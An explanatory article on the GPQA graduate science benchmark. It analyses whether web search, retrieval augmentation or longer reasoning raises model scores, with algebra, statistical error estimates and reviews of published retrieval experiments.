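# Whether retrieval or extended reasoning unlocks GPQA-style graduate science questions

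## The questions, the three kinds of help, and how to read a gain

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology that researchers use to test large language models. A team led by David Rein released it in 2023. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Specialists wrote the questions for other specialists, intending that a capable scientist from another field would fail even with a search engine, hence "Google-proof". Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* that GPQA has become one of the two benchmarks AI companies use most often in technical reports on their major models.

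A solver that fails a GPQA-style question may lack a fact, or have all the facts but combine them incorrectly. Search should fix the first problem, and longer reasoning should fix the second. The size of each gain is therefore evidence about why the questions are hard, though weaker evidence than it looks.

### How experts wrote and checked the questions

People with doctoral training wrote GPQA's questions in their own fields. Another expert in the same field answered each question and commented on it, the writer could revise it once, and a second expert answered the revised version. Three non-experts, skilled scientists from other fields, also tried each question with unrestricted web access. Right answers earned large bonuses, and the non-experts spent an average of more than half an hour on each question. The whole process cost about $120,000, which helps explain why the set is small.

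Experts answered each other's questions because their agreement is evidence that a question has a single right answer. They chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognized as their own. Those mistakes explained about a quarter of the disagreements, or about 9 of the missing 35 points. Up to 26% of the full collection therefore remains in doubt, either because the question is faulty or because it was too hard for the expert. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives both scores but wrongly describes the 74% as discounting flawed questions.

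The benchmark has three nested versions. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, reports 546 questions in the extended set, 448 in the main set and 198 in the Diamond set. The extended set contains every question the writers produced, before filtering. Most model developers report results on Diamond. A question could enter Diamond if both experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not, or if one expert was right and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Both *USA* and Zollicoffer and colleagues describe only the first, stricter rule. The looser rule is consistent with the expert accuracy of 81.3% that Balachandran and colleagues give for Diamond, which would have to be 100% if both experts had answered every question correctly.

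Comparisons with "human experts" need some care for this reason. *USA* gives 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts as scores on Diamond, although those figures describe larger versions of the benchmark. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a public software package that runs the test, gives an expert baseline of 69.7%. A model that scores 75% on Diamond is above the experts if the baseline is 65% or 69.7%, but below them if it is 81.3%. The 81.3% figure probably overstates the experts' accuracy if it comes from the same people whose correct answers put the questions into the set.

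The filter also affects how much search can help. Diamond keeps questions that at least two of three skilled non-experts got wrong even with a web browser. Questions that a person could answer by looking something up were unlikely to be included, so a small gain from search on Diamond is partly a result of how the team selected the questions. However, a model searches differently from a person and may fail for other reasons.

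### Why oversight researchers wanted such questions

The need for these questions came from work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than their supervisors. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of safety benchmarks, quotes the GPQA team's hope that the difficulty of the questions "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments".

Such experiments need a setup that *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) calls sandwiching, following a proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The model's ability on a task lies between that of two groups of people. Experts can do the task reliably. The model has most of the knowledge the task requires but answers unreliably. Non-experts understand the task but lack some of the knowledge or skill for it. They have to get trustworthy answers from the model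 without help from the experts, who only mark the results at the end.

The design fails if the non-experts can do the task alone, which can happen with ordinary exam questions. Bowman and colleagues tried it with five participants on MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. One participant scored 84% without the model, higher than the model itself, while the other four scored 57%. Bowman and colleagues left that person out of the results because someone who already has the missing knowledge cannot stand in for an overseer who lacks it. A search engine would make the problem worse. If one search finds the answer, the non-expert can check the model directly, and the experiment no longer tests oversight.

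GPQA was meant to close that route. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) uses it in a reduced form of sandwiching, with the answer key in place of the experts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also needed material beyond the judges' own knowledge, so for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* they built a set of claims about little-known technologies, such as mirror life. Their human judges' accuracy rose 16.3 percentage points, from 41.3% to 57.6%, after they read a debate between two AI systems. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

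### Facts, chains of steps, and recall

Researchers are wary of printing GPQA questions because a printed question can end up in a model's training data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) cites this risk and does not even paraphrase a question. An outline of two questions, without their numbers or answer options, is enough to show how different their difficulties can be.

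The example in the Inspect Evals documentation gives the very short lifetimes of two quantum states, and the solver has to pick an energy gap wide enough for an experimenter to tell the states apart. The solver needs to know one relation. The shorter a state's lifetime, the less sharply defined its energy is, with an uncertainty of roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by the lifetime. Without this relation the solver can't start, but with it the question takes only two divisions and a comparison with the options.

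A question from quantum computing requires a chain of steps. It asks for the set of operators that represents the depolarizing channel, a standard description of noise that scrambles a quantum bit with some probability. The definitions are in textbooks and on Wikipedia, but the solver still has to turn the channel's formula into operators with the right coefficients and check that together they satisfy a completeness condition. One of the experts who tested the question got it wrong and blamed carelessness, so the error did not come from a missing fact.

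Most questions require both knowledge and reasoning, and a question's subject is a poor guide to the mixture. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that either certifies a solution after checking its steps or declines to. On 65 Diamond questions, it certified all 7 in general physics but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry. The paper attributes the lower rate in chemistry to the multi-step reasoning in chemical synthesis. Balachandran and colleagues suggest instead that physics questions often need several simple mathematical steps, while chemistry and biology questions may depend more on knowledge or on field-specific steps. Both can be right about chemistry, because a synthesis problem requires knowing many reactions and applying them in order while keeping track of the molecule. Neither paper tested its explanation directly.

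A question has factual difficulty when the solver lacks a fact it needs, and inferential difficulty when the solver has the facts but fails to combine them correctly. Both depend on the solver as much as on the question. The energy-gap problem, for example, is factually difficult for a botanist but routine for a spectroscopist. Language models, like people, can also have recall failures, in which a fact is stored in the model's parameters but the model does not recall it while working on the question.

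Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often models fail to recall facts they have stored. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and had it continue the text or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked four questions without that context, two of which reversed the direction of the fact (for example, asking which club a band first played at, and asking which band played its first show there). The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. When the models could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not produce directly.

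These percentages are for encyclopaedia facts and may not carry over to graduate chemistry, where rarer facts matter more. Calderon and colleagues found that poor recall particularly affects rare facts. They also found that models recognise an answer among options more easily than they produce it, but this helps only to a limited extent on GPQA. The options include the final answer, but the model must still recall the facts needed to reach it unprompted.

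### Search, longer reasoning and supplied facts

Experiments on GPQA compare three kinds of help, usually against a closed-book baseline, in which the solver answers without search or documents.

Search comes in two forms. In retrieval augmentation, software searches a text collection or the web and places the passages it finds in the model's prompt, usually before the model starts on the problem. In agentic search, the model decides during its reasoning when to search and what to search for. The difference matters for long problems because a solver often learns which fact it needs only halfway through. A search on the wording of the question may return a general article that lacks that fact.

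Longer reasoning covers several techniques. A model's chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer, and a reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1, is one trained to write a long chain of thought. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. It can go toward a longer chain of thought or toward more attempts, as in a majority vote, where the experimenter samples many answers to one question and takes the most common.

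In the remaining kind of help, the experimenter gives the solver the needed facts. The result no longer depends on whether a search finds them, so this comes closest to a direct test of factual difficulty. The test is still imperfect, because whoever picks the facts has already worked out which ones matter, and on some questions that is much of the difficulty.

Gains in these experiments can sound larger or smaller depending on the unit. A rise from 30% to 33% is 3 percentage points, or a relative gain of 10%.

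### A simple model of the score

A small piece of algebra shows what the gains should look like if facts and inference are separate. Let K be the chance that all the facts a question needs are available to the solver, from memory or from outside. Let R be the chance that the solver combines them correctly once they are available. The solver reaches the answer by proper means with probability K × R. Otherwise it guesses among four options and is right a quarter of the time. The expected score is K × R + (1 − K × R)/4, which simplifies to

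accuracy = 1/4 + 3/4 × K × R.

Solver A, which knows most of the facts but combines them badly, could have the same closed-book score of 45.25% as Solver B, which combines facts well but knows few of them.

| Solver and change | K | R | K × R | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, closed-book | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 45.25% |
| A, with every fact available | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 47.5% |
| A, with better inference | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 79% |
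| B, closed-book | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 45.25% |
| B, with perfect inference | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 47.5% |
| B, with many more facts | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 79% |

A perfect library raises solver A's score by 2.25 points, while better inference raises it by almost 34. The pattern reverses for solver B. We can distinguish the two solvers by how much each kind of help raises their scores, but not from a single closed-book score.

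The formula also limits how much facts alone can help. Raising K to 1 adds at most 3/4 × R × (1 − K), so a solver with weak inference gains little from documents, however many facts it was missing. An experiment that supplies the facts can in principle recover both K and R. If K is 1 once the facts are in the prompt, solver A's score of 47.5% implies R = (0.475 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.3. Subtracting 25 points from each of its two scores leaves 20.25 without the supplied facts and 22.5 with them, and dividing the first by the second gives K = 0.9.

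K is the chance that all the facts a question needs are available, so it falls quickly as the number of facts grows. If a question needs five facts and the solver has each with an independent chance of 90%, K is 0.59. A search that finds only one of two missing facts doesn't help, because the solver still lacks the other. A poor result from retrieval therefore doesn't prove that the solver already had the facts, since the search may have been incomplete.

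### Where the model breaks down

In the formula, search changes only K and reasoning changes only R. This is its weak point, because each kind of help can change both.

Longer reasoning can raise K. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested the same models with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning helped even on simple factual questions that don't require working through steps. Part of the effect did not depend on the reasoning's content. When they replaced the chain of thought of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a meaningless phrase repeated to the same length, accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another.

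The rest came largely from related facts that the model wrote down while reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that gave the answer away, and gave the short list back to the model with reasoning switched off. The list recovered most of the benefit, measured as the chance that at least one of many sampled answers was right. But a chain of thought that contained false facts was more likely to end in a false answer.

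*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports a much smaller effect. Adding an instruction to think step by step raised one model's recall of facts by only about 1 point. But the models in that experiment were already reasoning models, so the figure measures what the instruction adds and is weak evidence about the value of reasoning as a whole.

Suppose a solver with K = 0.6 and R = 0.6 scores 52% on GPQA. Longer reasoning then helps it recall half of the facts it was missing, a proportion within the range that Calderon and colleagues found for stored facts, but leaves R unchanged. K rises to 0.8 and the score to 61%. A reader might wrongly conclude from the 9-point gain that the questions require difficult inference, when the whole gain came from better recall.

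Search can raise R in the same way. A query about an unfamiliar calculation may find lecture notes that solve a similar problem line by line, and the solver can copy the method. In the worst case, the search finds the question itself with its answer, a form of contamination that makes both K and R irrelevant.

The guessing term is also rough. A solver with partial knowledge can often rule out one or two options and do better than 1 in 4. In the depolarizing-channel question, for example, a solver can discard any option that fails the completeness condition without deriving the operators. But a well-made wrong option can attract a half-informed solver and push the score below chance.

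Averaging K and R over a whole question set can also distort the predicted score. If a solver has K = R = 1 on half the questions and K = R = 0 on the rest, both averages are 0.5 and the formula predicts 43.75%, but the true expected score is 62.5%. Values of K and R calculated from published scores are rough, and their second decimal place is meaningless.

### How large a gain has to be

GPQA is small, and many reported gains are no larger than chance would produce. The standard error of a score p on n questions is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is how far the score would typically move with a different set of questions of the same kind. It is about 3.5 points for a score near 60% on Diamond's 198 questions, and about 2.2 points for a score near 30% on the main set's 448. The error shrinks as scores approach 100%. The Inspect Evals documentation reports values that match the formula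 from real runs on Diamond: 3.4 points at a score of 65.2%, 3.2 at 71.7%, and 1.8 at 92.9%.

A gain is the difference between two scores, each with some error. If the scores came from separate samples of questions, two results near 60% on Diamond would have to differ by almost 10 points to pass the usual 95% test. Solver A's gain of 2.25 points from a perfect library amounts to four or five questions, too few to detect in one run of Diamond. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, applies the same caution to companies' claims. It lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 86.4% as reported by Google and 84.8% by its own measurement, with a standard error of 2.6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

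Results by subject are much less reliable. Balachandran and colleagues count 86 physics questions in Diamond, 93 in chemistry and only 19 in biology. One answer moves the biology score by 5 points, and a biology score near 60% has a standard error of about 11 points. Claims that search or reasoning helps with biology in particular can depend on two or three questions.

Comparisons on the same questions are somewhat more precise than these figures suggest. When one model takes Diamond closed-book and then again with search, only the questions whose result changes affect the difference between its scores, which removes much of the luck of having drawn an easy or a hard set. Suppose the model answers 119 questions correctly without search and 131 with it, a gain of about 6 points. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, their difference has a standard error of 4.8 points, and the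 gain is not statistically significant. Suppose further that search turned 24 wrong answers into right ones and 12 right answers into wrong ones. The standard error calculated from those 36 changes is 3.0 points, which puts the same gain at the edge of significance. Few papers publish the answers question by question, so a reader usually has only the two totals and has to use the wider margin.

Repeated runs help in a more limited way, by averaging out some of the variation in a model's answers from one attempt to the next without adding to the 198 questions. The Inspect Evals package runs each question four times by default.

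## Non-experts with web access, and GPT-4 with a search tool

Zollicoffer and colleagues report that GPQA's non-expert testers answered 34% of questions correctly, with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour per question. Random guessing scores 25%. Experts in the question's own field scored 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they later recognized as their own.

The non-experts scored 34%, 9 points above chance, so they could evidently solve some of the questions. The gap is too large to be luck, since the standard error on about 500 questions is only 2 points, even if the three non-experts' answers to each question count as only one. By the formula accuracy = 1/4 + 3/4 × K × R, the non-experts solved about 12% of questions without guessing, and the experts, who scored 65%, solved 53%.

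The 12% estimate depends heavily on how often non-experts guess correctly when they don't know the answer. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which looks for faulty questions in benchmarks, GPQA's question writers designed the wrong options to draw non-experts toward a plausible answer. If those options cut the success rate of guesses to 15%, a 34% score means that the non-experts solved 22% of the questions. If they could instead always rule out one option and guess among the other three, they solved about 1%.

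The test also had no group of non-experts who worked without the web, so the 34% score does not show how much web access helped. Searching may have raised the non-experts' score from 25% to 34%, or they may have reached 34% from general scientific knowledge and found nothing useful online. Either way, web access was not enough for most questions.

### Why non-experts score even lower on Diamond

A question entered Diamond only if at least two of its three non-experts got it wrong, so the non-experts' score on Diamond cannot exceed 33.3%. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, lists their score as 34% on its results page, *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, which is above that maximum.

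The filter lowers the score even when the questions it keeps are no harder than the ones it discards. If three people guess at random on every question, all three are wrong on 42% of the questions and exactly one is right on another 42%. The filter keeps both groups and discards the remaining 16%. The guessers' score on the kept questions is 16.7%, but they would get 25% if they guessed again. Similarly, if each person has an independent 34% chance of answering each question correctly, their score on the kept questions is 20%, but a new group of equal ability would score 34% on them.

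A low non-expert score on Diamond therefore partly results from the selection rule and adds little evidence beyond the 34%. Questions do differ in difficulty, so part of the drop would probably remain in a retest with new people, though only a retest could show how much.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) came close to running a retest in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They recruited online fact-checkers for a study of how people and AI systems can work together, and report their answers to 88 Diamond questions. Individual participants scored 38.3%, and the majority answer was right 44.3% of the time. Both scores exceed the ceiling of 33.3%, and scores should rise on a retest.

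The size of the change is hard to interpret because some differences from the original test probably raised the score and others probably lowered it. Participants could use AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. The correct answer was always the first option, which rewarded anyone who picked that option when unsure. But the participants were not selected scientists, and they averaged only about three minutes per question across the whole study. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, recommends that developers report how much time and which resources people had, because a badly run test can make human performance look worse than it is.

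### Four ways to fail with a browser

Non-experts with web access can get GPQA questions wrong for several reasons, which involve different kinds of difficulty.

| What goes wrong | Kind of difficulty | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is not on the open web | Factual | Access to the book or journal that has it |
| The searcher does not know what to look for | Factual, although the fact may be easy to find | A hint that names the fact |
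| The searcher finds the right page but cannot understand it | Factual if definitions are missing, inferential if the argument is too hard to follow | Background teaching |
| The searcher understands the facts but combines them incorrectly | Inferential | More time, or practice with similar problems |

Non-experts probably fail the two questions outlined earlier for different reasons. The energy-gap question depends on a relation that it doesn't mention. Any introduction to quantum mechanics covers that relation, but a botanist who has never heard of it has no obvious search term and may spend half an hour reading about atomic spectra.

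The depolarizing-channel question names its subject, so a search for those two words leads straight to the formula. A biologist who finds it still has to learn what the symbols mean, which requires facts they lack, and then derive the operators, which requires inference. If they give up at the notation, their failure does not show whether the algebra would also have been too hard.

Each of these failures is recorded as a wrong answer, so the 34% score doesn't show how common each one was. To separate them, researchers would need a log of what each person searched for and read, or a second group of non-experts who were given the relevant facts along with the question. If the second group still failed, the missing facts could not have been the only obstacle.

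### Biology tests that gave both groups the web

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful comparison on a different set of science questions because both experts and novices had web access. The study tested how much AI systems help people with no training in biology. Participants in the control condition could search the web but had to avoid AI, including the summaries that search engines now display.

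Ten novices, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, worked on the written questions. They had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes and could use any resource except AI systems and colleagues. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices without AI scored 5.1% and the experts 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the scores were 10.4% and 31.0%.

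All four scores look low beside GPQA's because the solver has to pick out every true statement from a list of 4 to 10. With four statements, a random selection is right about 1 time in 16, so the novices' 5.1% may be no better than guessing on the shortest lists. The ratios between expert and novice scores are easier to compare. Experts scored about four times as high as novices on the virology questions and three times as high on the pathogen questions. On GPQA, the ratio after correcting for guessing is also about four (53% to 12%). The similarity is partly a coincidence, since GPQA's non-experts were scientists and these novices were not.

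The novices had at least three times as long as the experts, so a lack of time doesn't explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues also collected each novice's best answer every half hour, and the scores of those working without AI hardly changed over time. We would expect this if novices didn't know what to look for or couldn't use what they found, but not if they were slowly working toward the answer.

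The novices also judged their own answers poorly. Across all the study's tasks, novices without AI who said they were 100% confident were right only about 35% of the time. A person who finds a plausible page and misreads it has no reason to keep searching.

Having the right source may have helped participants on one task in the study, a long virology problem that came with the published paper describing its method. Participants with AI did no better (53%) than those without it (58%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that, because the paper was provided, participants had to read rather than search the literature. If so, much of the difficulty of other tasks may lie in finding the source. But these participants had science backgrounds and up to 13 hours, and the grading was different, so their 58% is not comparable with the 5.1% and 10.4%. Nobody attempted the task without the paper, so the study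 did not measure how much the paper helped.

### GPT-4 with a search tool

In a similar experiment in 2023, GPQA tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with a search tool. Zollicoffer and colleagues give only one score for GPT-4 at the benchmark's release, 39%, which does not show how much search helped. That is 5 points above the non-experts' score, a difference that could be due to chance on a question set of this size.

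GPT-4 could decline to answer, so a separate score for search would depend on how the experimenter counts the questions it declined. For example, a model might score 40% closed-book, then decline 40% of the questions when given search and get half of the others right. Its score falls to 30% if declined questions count as wrong, and stays at 40% if the experimenter replaces them with random guesses. It rises to 46% if the experimenter uses the model's closed-book answers instead and these are right at the usual rate. The 46% is probably too generous, since a model is likely to decline questions on which its closed-book answers are also weak.

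Models of that period often declined to answer and used search badly even when the facts were easy to find. *FanOutQA* (2024) is a benchmark of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In its closed-book test, GPT-4 refused to answer 44% of the questions, while the newer GPT-4-turbo refused 5%. Most models did worse with a Wikipedia search tool than without one. The small model Mistral-7B went into endless loops when searching.

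The information on Wikipedia was sufficient for people. On a measure of how much of the expected answer appears in the response, people with access to Wikipedia scored 68.5%, while closed-book models scored between 34.1% and 47.0%. Models that could take in more text at once tended to be more accurate, possibly because the others could not handle long articles.

This weakens any conclusion about GPQA from the 2023 trial. Search would help only a little if the questions required difficult inference, but also if GPT-4 searched for the wrong things or lost track of the problem while reading. On FanOutQA, the second explanation is more likely because people using the same source did well. On GPQA, non-experts with web access also did badly, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

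### What "Google-proof" means

The questions are called "Google-proof" because capable non-experts with web access mostly failed to answer them. Readers often infer that the questions require reasoning, since search would otherwise have been enough. *gpqa is not a reasoning benchmark*, a critical essay published by From the New World, argues instead that answering such questions shows that a model can retrieve information that search engines cannot, and that this is not reasoning.

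The first reading assumes that search gave the non-experts all the facts they needed. But a question about an unpublished laboratory trick could be Google-proof without requiring any inference. The assumption also fails for the energy-gap question if the searcher never finds the relation.

The filter also tends to remove questions that need only reasoning. The non-experts were good scientists with plenty of time, so they could often have solved a puzzle that required only careful general reasoning. Questions that most of them fail are more likely to require a fact, a method or a practised way of thinking specific to the field. It is therefore more accurate to read "Google-proof" as "needs expertise" than as "needs reasoning".

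The essay's claim that the questions only test retrieval is hard to reconcile with the mistakes that experts later recognized as their own. Someone who can see what went wrong usually had the facts already and used them incorrectly. *From the New World* itself attributes many of the experts' errors to the difficulty of the questions, which also fits poorly with that claim.

Specialist knowledge still matters a great deal on questions that call for explanation and reasoning. *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark of chemical reasoning, put 600 questions to eight chemists, who averaged 73.3%. The best scored 80% overall, but one reached 94.1% on questions from his own domain. *ChemExplain* attributes individual errors to the limits of each expert's knowledge. All eight were trained chemists, so weak general chemical reasoning probably didn't cause the errors. However, specialists also have more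 practice at the reasoning their field requires, and the 94.1% score could come from as few as 17 questions.

A defender of the "needs reasoning" reading can reply that expertise includes knowing which facts matter. An organic chemist who sees a bulky strong base and a very low temperature knows to ask which proton comes off fastest and ignores most of the other details. A biologist could look up every reagent in the question and still miss this. Choosing the relevant fact from many true ones is a kind of judgment that resembles inference more than recall.

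The reply is a good one, but it makes the distinction between factual and inferential difficulty depend on the experiment. With a browser, the biologist never finds the rule about fast and slow proton removal, so he or she lacks a fact. With an organic chemistry textbook, the same biologist has the rule but fails to pick it out from thousands of others, which looks like a failure of inference. If an experimenter puts the rule in the question, the biologist no longer has to choose it and may get the answer right.

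## Retrieved passages given to ordinary models

In the 2023 trial, GPT-4 had to decide what to search for, and it may have chosen badly. Single-pass retrieval, the simplest form of retrieval augmentation, takes that decision away from the model. Several groups tried it on GPQA in 2025 with ordinary language models rather than reasoning models.

### One search before the model starts

The software splits a large collection of text into short passages. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The encoder also turns the question into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the question's numbers by the corresponding numbers of each passage and adds up the products. The passages with the highest totals count as the nearest, and the software puts the top few into the prompt with the question.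 The model then writes its answer.

This kind of search favours passages that resemble the question, which are not always the useful ones. Su, Yen and colleagues (2024) built the retrieval benchmark *BRIGHT* around this problem. Queries in older benchmarks look like ordinary web searches, and matching keywords or meaning is usually enough for them, but it is not enough for many complex questions.

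### A collection of 380 billion words

Earlier attempts to use retrieval to help models with hard exams had mostly failed. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) blamed the text collections being searched, which were often limited to Wikipedia. They built a much broader one, CompactDS, with 380 billion words from web pages, books, academic papers, educational PDFs, mathematics sites, code and question-and-answer forums. They kept only about a fifth of the text in their web crawl, partly by filtering pages for educational value.

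The collection contains about 1.9 billion passages of up to 256 words. Holding the full number lists for all of them in memory would take more than 5 terabytes, so the search has two stages. The first stage uses compressed lists and searches only the groups of passages closest to the question. It is fast but approximate and produces up to 1,000 candidates. The second stage uses a larger encoder to compare the question with each candidate exactly. The best 3 or 10 passages go into the prompt, with the closest match last, next to the question.

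Lyu and colleagues removed every paragraph that overlapped with a test question by more than 70%, because a copy of a question in the collection would spoil the experiment. They measured overlap as the number of 13-word sequences the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined. This catches near copies but can miss a question inside a longer text. A paragraph twice as long as the question it contains has an overlap of only about 50%, so it stays. The copies that were removed had probably not been helping, since GPQA scores rose slightly without them in a test on eight of the sources.

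### A gain of 11 questions

The main test used Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, on the 448 questions of the GPQA main set. The model wrote a chain of thought in every condition. The overall scores below are calculated from its published subject scores, assuming the set has 187 physics, 78 biology and 183 chemistry questions, because with those counts each subject score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers.

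| Llama 3.1 8B | Physics | Biology | Chemistry | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 26.7% | 47.4% | 25.7% | 29.9% |
| 3 passages | 33.2% | 39.7% | 28.4% | 32.4% |
| 10 passages | 29.4% | 47.4% | 29.0% | 32.4% |
| 10 passages, approximate search only | 31.6% | 48.7% | 27.3% | 32.8% |

The model got 134 questions right closed-book and 145 with either 3 or 10 passages, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. With 3 passages, it improved most in physics but got six fewer biology questions right. With 10, the biology score returned to its closed-book level and most of the physics gain disappeared. The best biology result in the table is one question above the closed-book score.

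Lyu and colleagues report a 14% relative gain on GPQA, and they calculate such gains from the best configuration. Taking the best retrieval result in each subject from the table gives 153 correct answers, or 34.2%. This is 14% above the closed-book score in relative terms, but only 4.2 percentage points. None of the three retrieval setups reached 34.2% on its own. Lyu and colleagues also report a 36% relative gain in physics, although a rise from 26.7% to 33.2% is only 24%.

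The result improved when Llama first rated how helpful each candidate passage was and only the highest-rated ones went into the prompt. The subject scores then add up to 161 correct answers, or 35.9%. In the conference version of the paper, which has the same title, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2026) raise the claimed gain to 26%. This would mean a score of about 37.7% if the closed-book score is still 29.9%.

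The gain of 2.5 points is smaller than its standard error, about 3.1 points if we treat the two scores as separate samples. Comparing the answers question by question might not reduce that error much, because by the formula for K and R, the model solved only about 7% of the questions closed-book and guessed on the other 419. If the passages make it guess afresh on all of those, about 157 answers should switch between right and wrong by luck alone, and the number of correct answers would typically change by 12 or 13.

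Some of the paper's other results are hard to explain except by chance. Using GitHub code as the only source raised the physics score to 32.1%, nearly as high as the full collection did. Using one set of academic papers as the only source raised the overall score by 20 questions, but removing those papers from the full collection also raised it, by 15 questions. A version with 1% of the collection scored 37.1% with three passages, against 32.4% for the full version. The full version contains everything in the small one, so missing text can't explain the difference. The larger collection may contain more passages that resemble the question but distract the model.

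### Why a larger model lost points

Lyu and colleagues ran the same test, with ten passages, on three other models.

| Model | Closed-book | With retrieval | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.6% | 31.0% | +11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9% | 32.4% | +11 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.9% | 37.9% | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.2% | 57.1% | −18 |

The 70-billion-parameter model did worse in every subject, falling from 64.2% to 62.0% in physics, from 78.2% to 73.1% in biology and from 50.8% to 45.4% in chemistry. The overall drop of 4 points has a standard error of 3.3 if the scores are treated as independent samples, so it could be due to chance. In a question-by-question comparison, the drop would be significant at the 95% level if fewer than about 85 answers changed between right and wrong.

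Lyu and colleagues suggest that retrieval stopped helping because the larger model was already so much better at answering closed-book, possibly thanks to a stronger chain of thought. This could explain why retrieval brought no gain, but not why it caused a loss. Passages can't remove facts from a model, so they must have interfered with its recall or its reasoning.

A plausible but irrelevant passage could do this by leading the model away from a method it would otherwise have used. Such distractions hurt a weak model less, because most of its right answers are guesses. Suppose ten passages let any model solve 20 new questions but stop it from solving one in five of those it would have solved closed-book. By the formula, Llama 3.1 8B solves about 29 questions without guessing, so it gains 20 and loses 6. The 70B model solves about 216, so it gains 20 and loses 43. After allowing for lucky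 guesses, the scores change by about +11 and −17 questions, close to the actual +11 and −18. The match is weak evidence, because two adjustable numbers can easily fit a few noisy results. But the example shows how equally good passages could help a weak model and hurt a strong one.

The biology scores are consistent with this. All four models scored highest in biology when tested closed-book, and adding ten passages from the full search didn't raise any model's biology score.

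The length of the prompt is a less likely cause. Lyu and colleagues found that models began to return blank answers on GPQA and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, when given more than ten passages. But with ten passages and a chain of thought, the 70B model improved on MATH from 72.3% to 77.0%, so retrieved text doesn't always disrupt its reasoning. The web has many worked solutions to competition problems, and probably far fewer to problems like GPQA's. A high closed-book score doesn't rule out a gain on GPQA either, since retrieval from the same collection raised the Diamond score of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model.

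### Google Search in the same procedure

Lyu and colleagues also tried Google Search in place of their collection, keeping most of the procedure the same. The software sent each question to Google, opened at most ten results, cut them into passages of up to 512 words and gave Llama 3.1 8B the three nearest. It dropped any paragraph that shared a 13-word sequence with the question, a much stricter filter than the one for CompactDS.

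The model scored 31.9%, two questions fewer than with CompactDS. With only the PDFs from the results, it scored 34.6%, 12 questions more. With only the web pages, it scored 31.9%, the same as with both.

The web has many PDFs of lecture notes and problem-set solutions, which Lyu and colleagues say are largely missing from CompactDS. If these documents caused the higher score, they may have supplied methods as well as facts. One question concerns the commutator of two gamma matrices, which appear in the relativistic theory of the electron. CompactDS returned a related passage that was not enough to solve it, while Google found a text with the exact expression and an explanation of its physical meaning. However, the 12-question advantage could be due to chance.

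The software also failed to open many of the pages Google found, because the sites block automated visitors. A person with a browser could have read those pages, so GPQA's non-experts had access to more of the web than Llama did. They scored 34%, no better than Llama did with PDFs.

### A search trained on hard questions

A better encoder might find more useful passages in the same text. In *ReasonIR*, Shao, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder for this purpose. They had a language model read a document and write a difficult question that the document would help to answer, without referring to the document's specific terms. The model then wrote a decoy, a text that looks relevant to the question but doesn't help answer it. Training moved the encoder's list of numbers for the question closer to the useful document's list and further from the decoy's.

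Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered the questions using passages from a large web collection. Its score rose from 31.3% closed-book to 38.4%, a gain of 7.1 points, or 23% in relative terms. Both scores match whole numbers of questions on Diamond, where the gain is 14 questions. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, the difference has a standard error of about 4.8 points, so this larger gain isn't statistically significant either.

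With you.com, a commercial search engine, the same model scored 33.8%, answering nine fewer questions correctly. Shao and colleagues take this as evidence that a good encoder and collection can beat a web search. They also tested the two encoders that CompactDS uses, and the generally better one did worse on GPQA. The larger encoder scored 20.9 out of 100 on BRIGHT and 32.3% on GPQA, while the smaller scored 11.1 and 36.4%. Either BRIGHT is a poor guide to which passages help on GPQA, or differences of this size are mostly noise.

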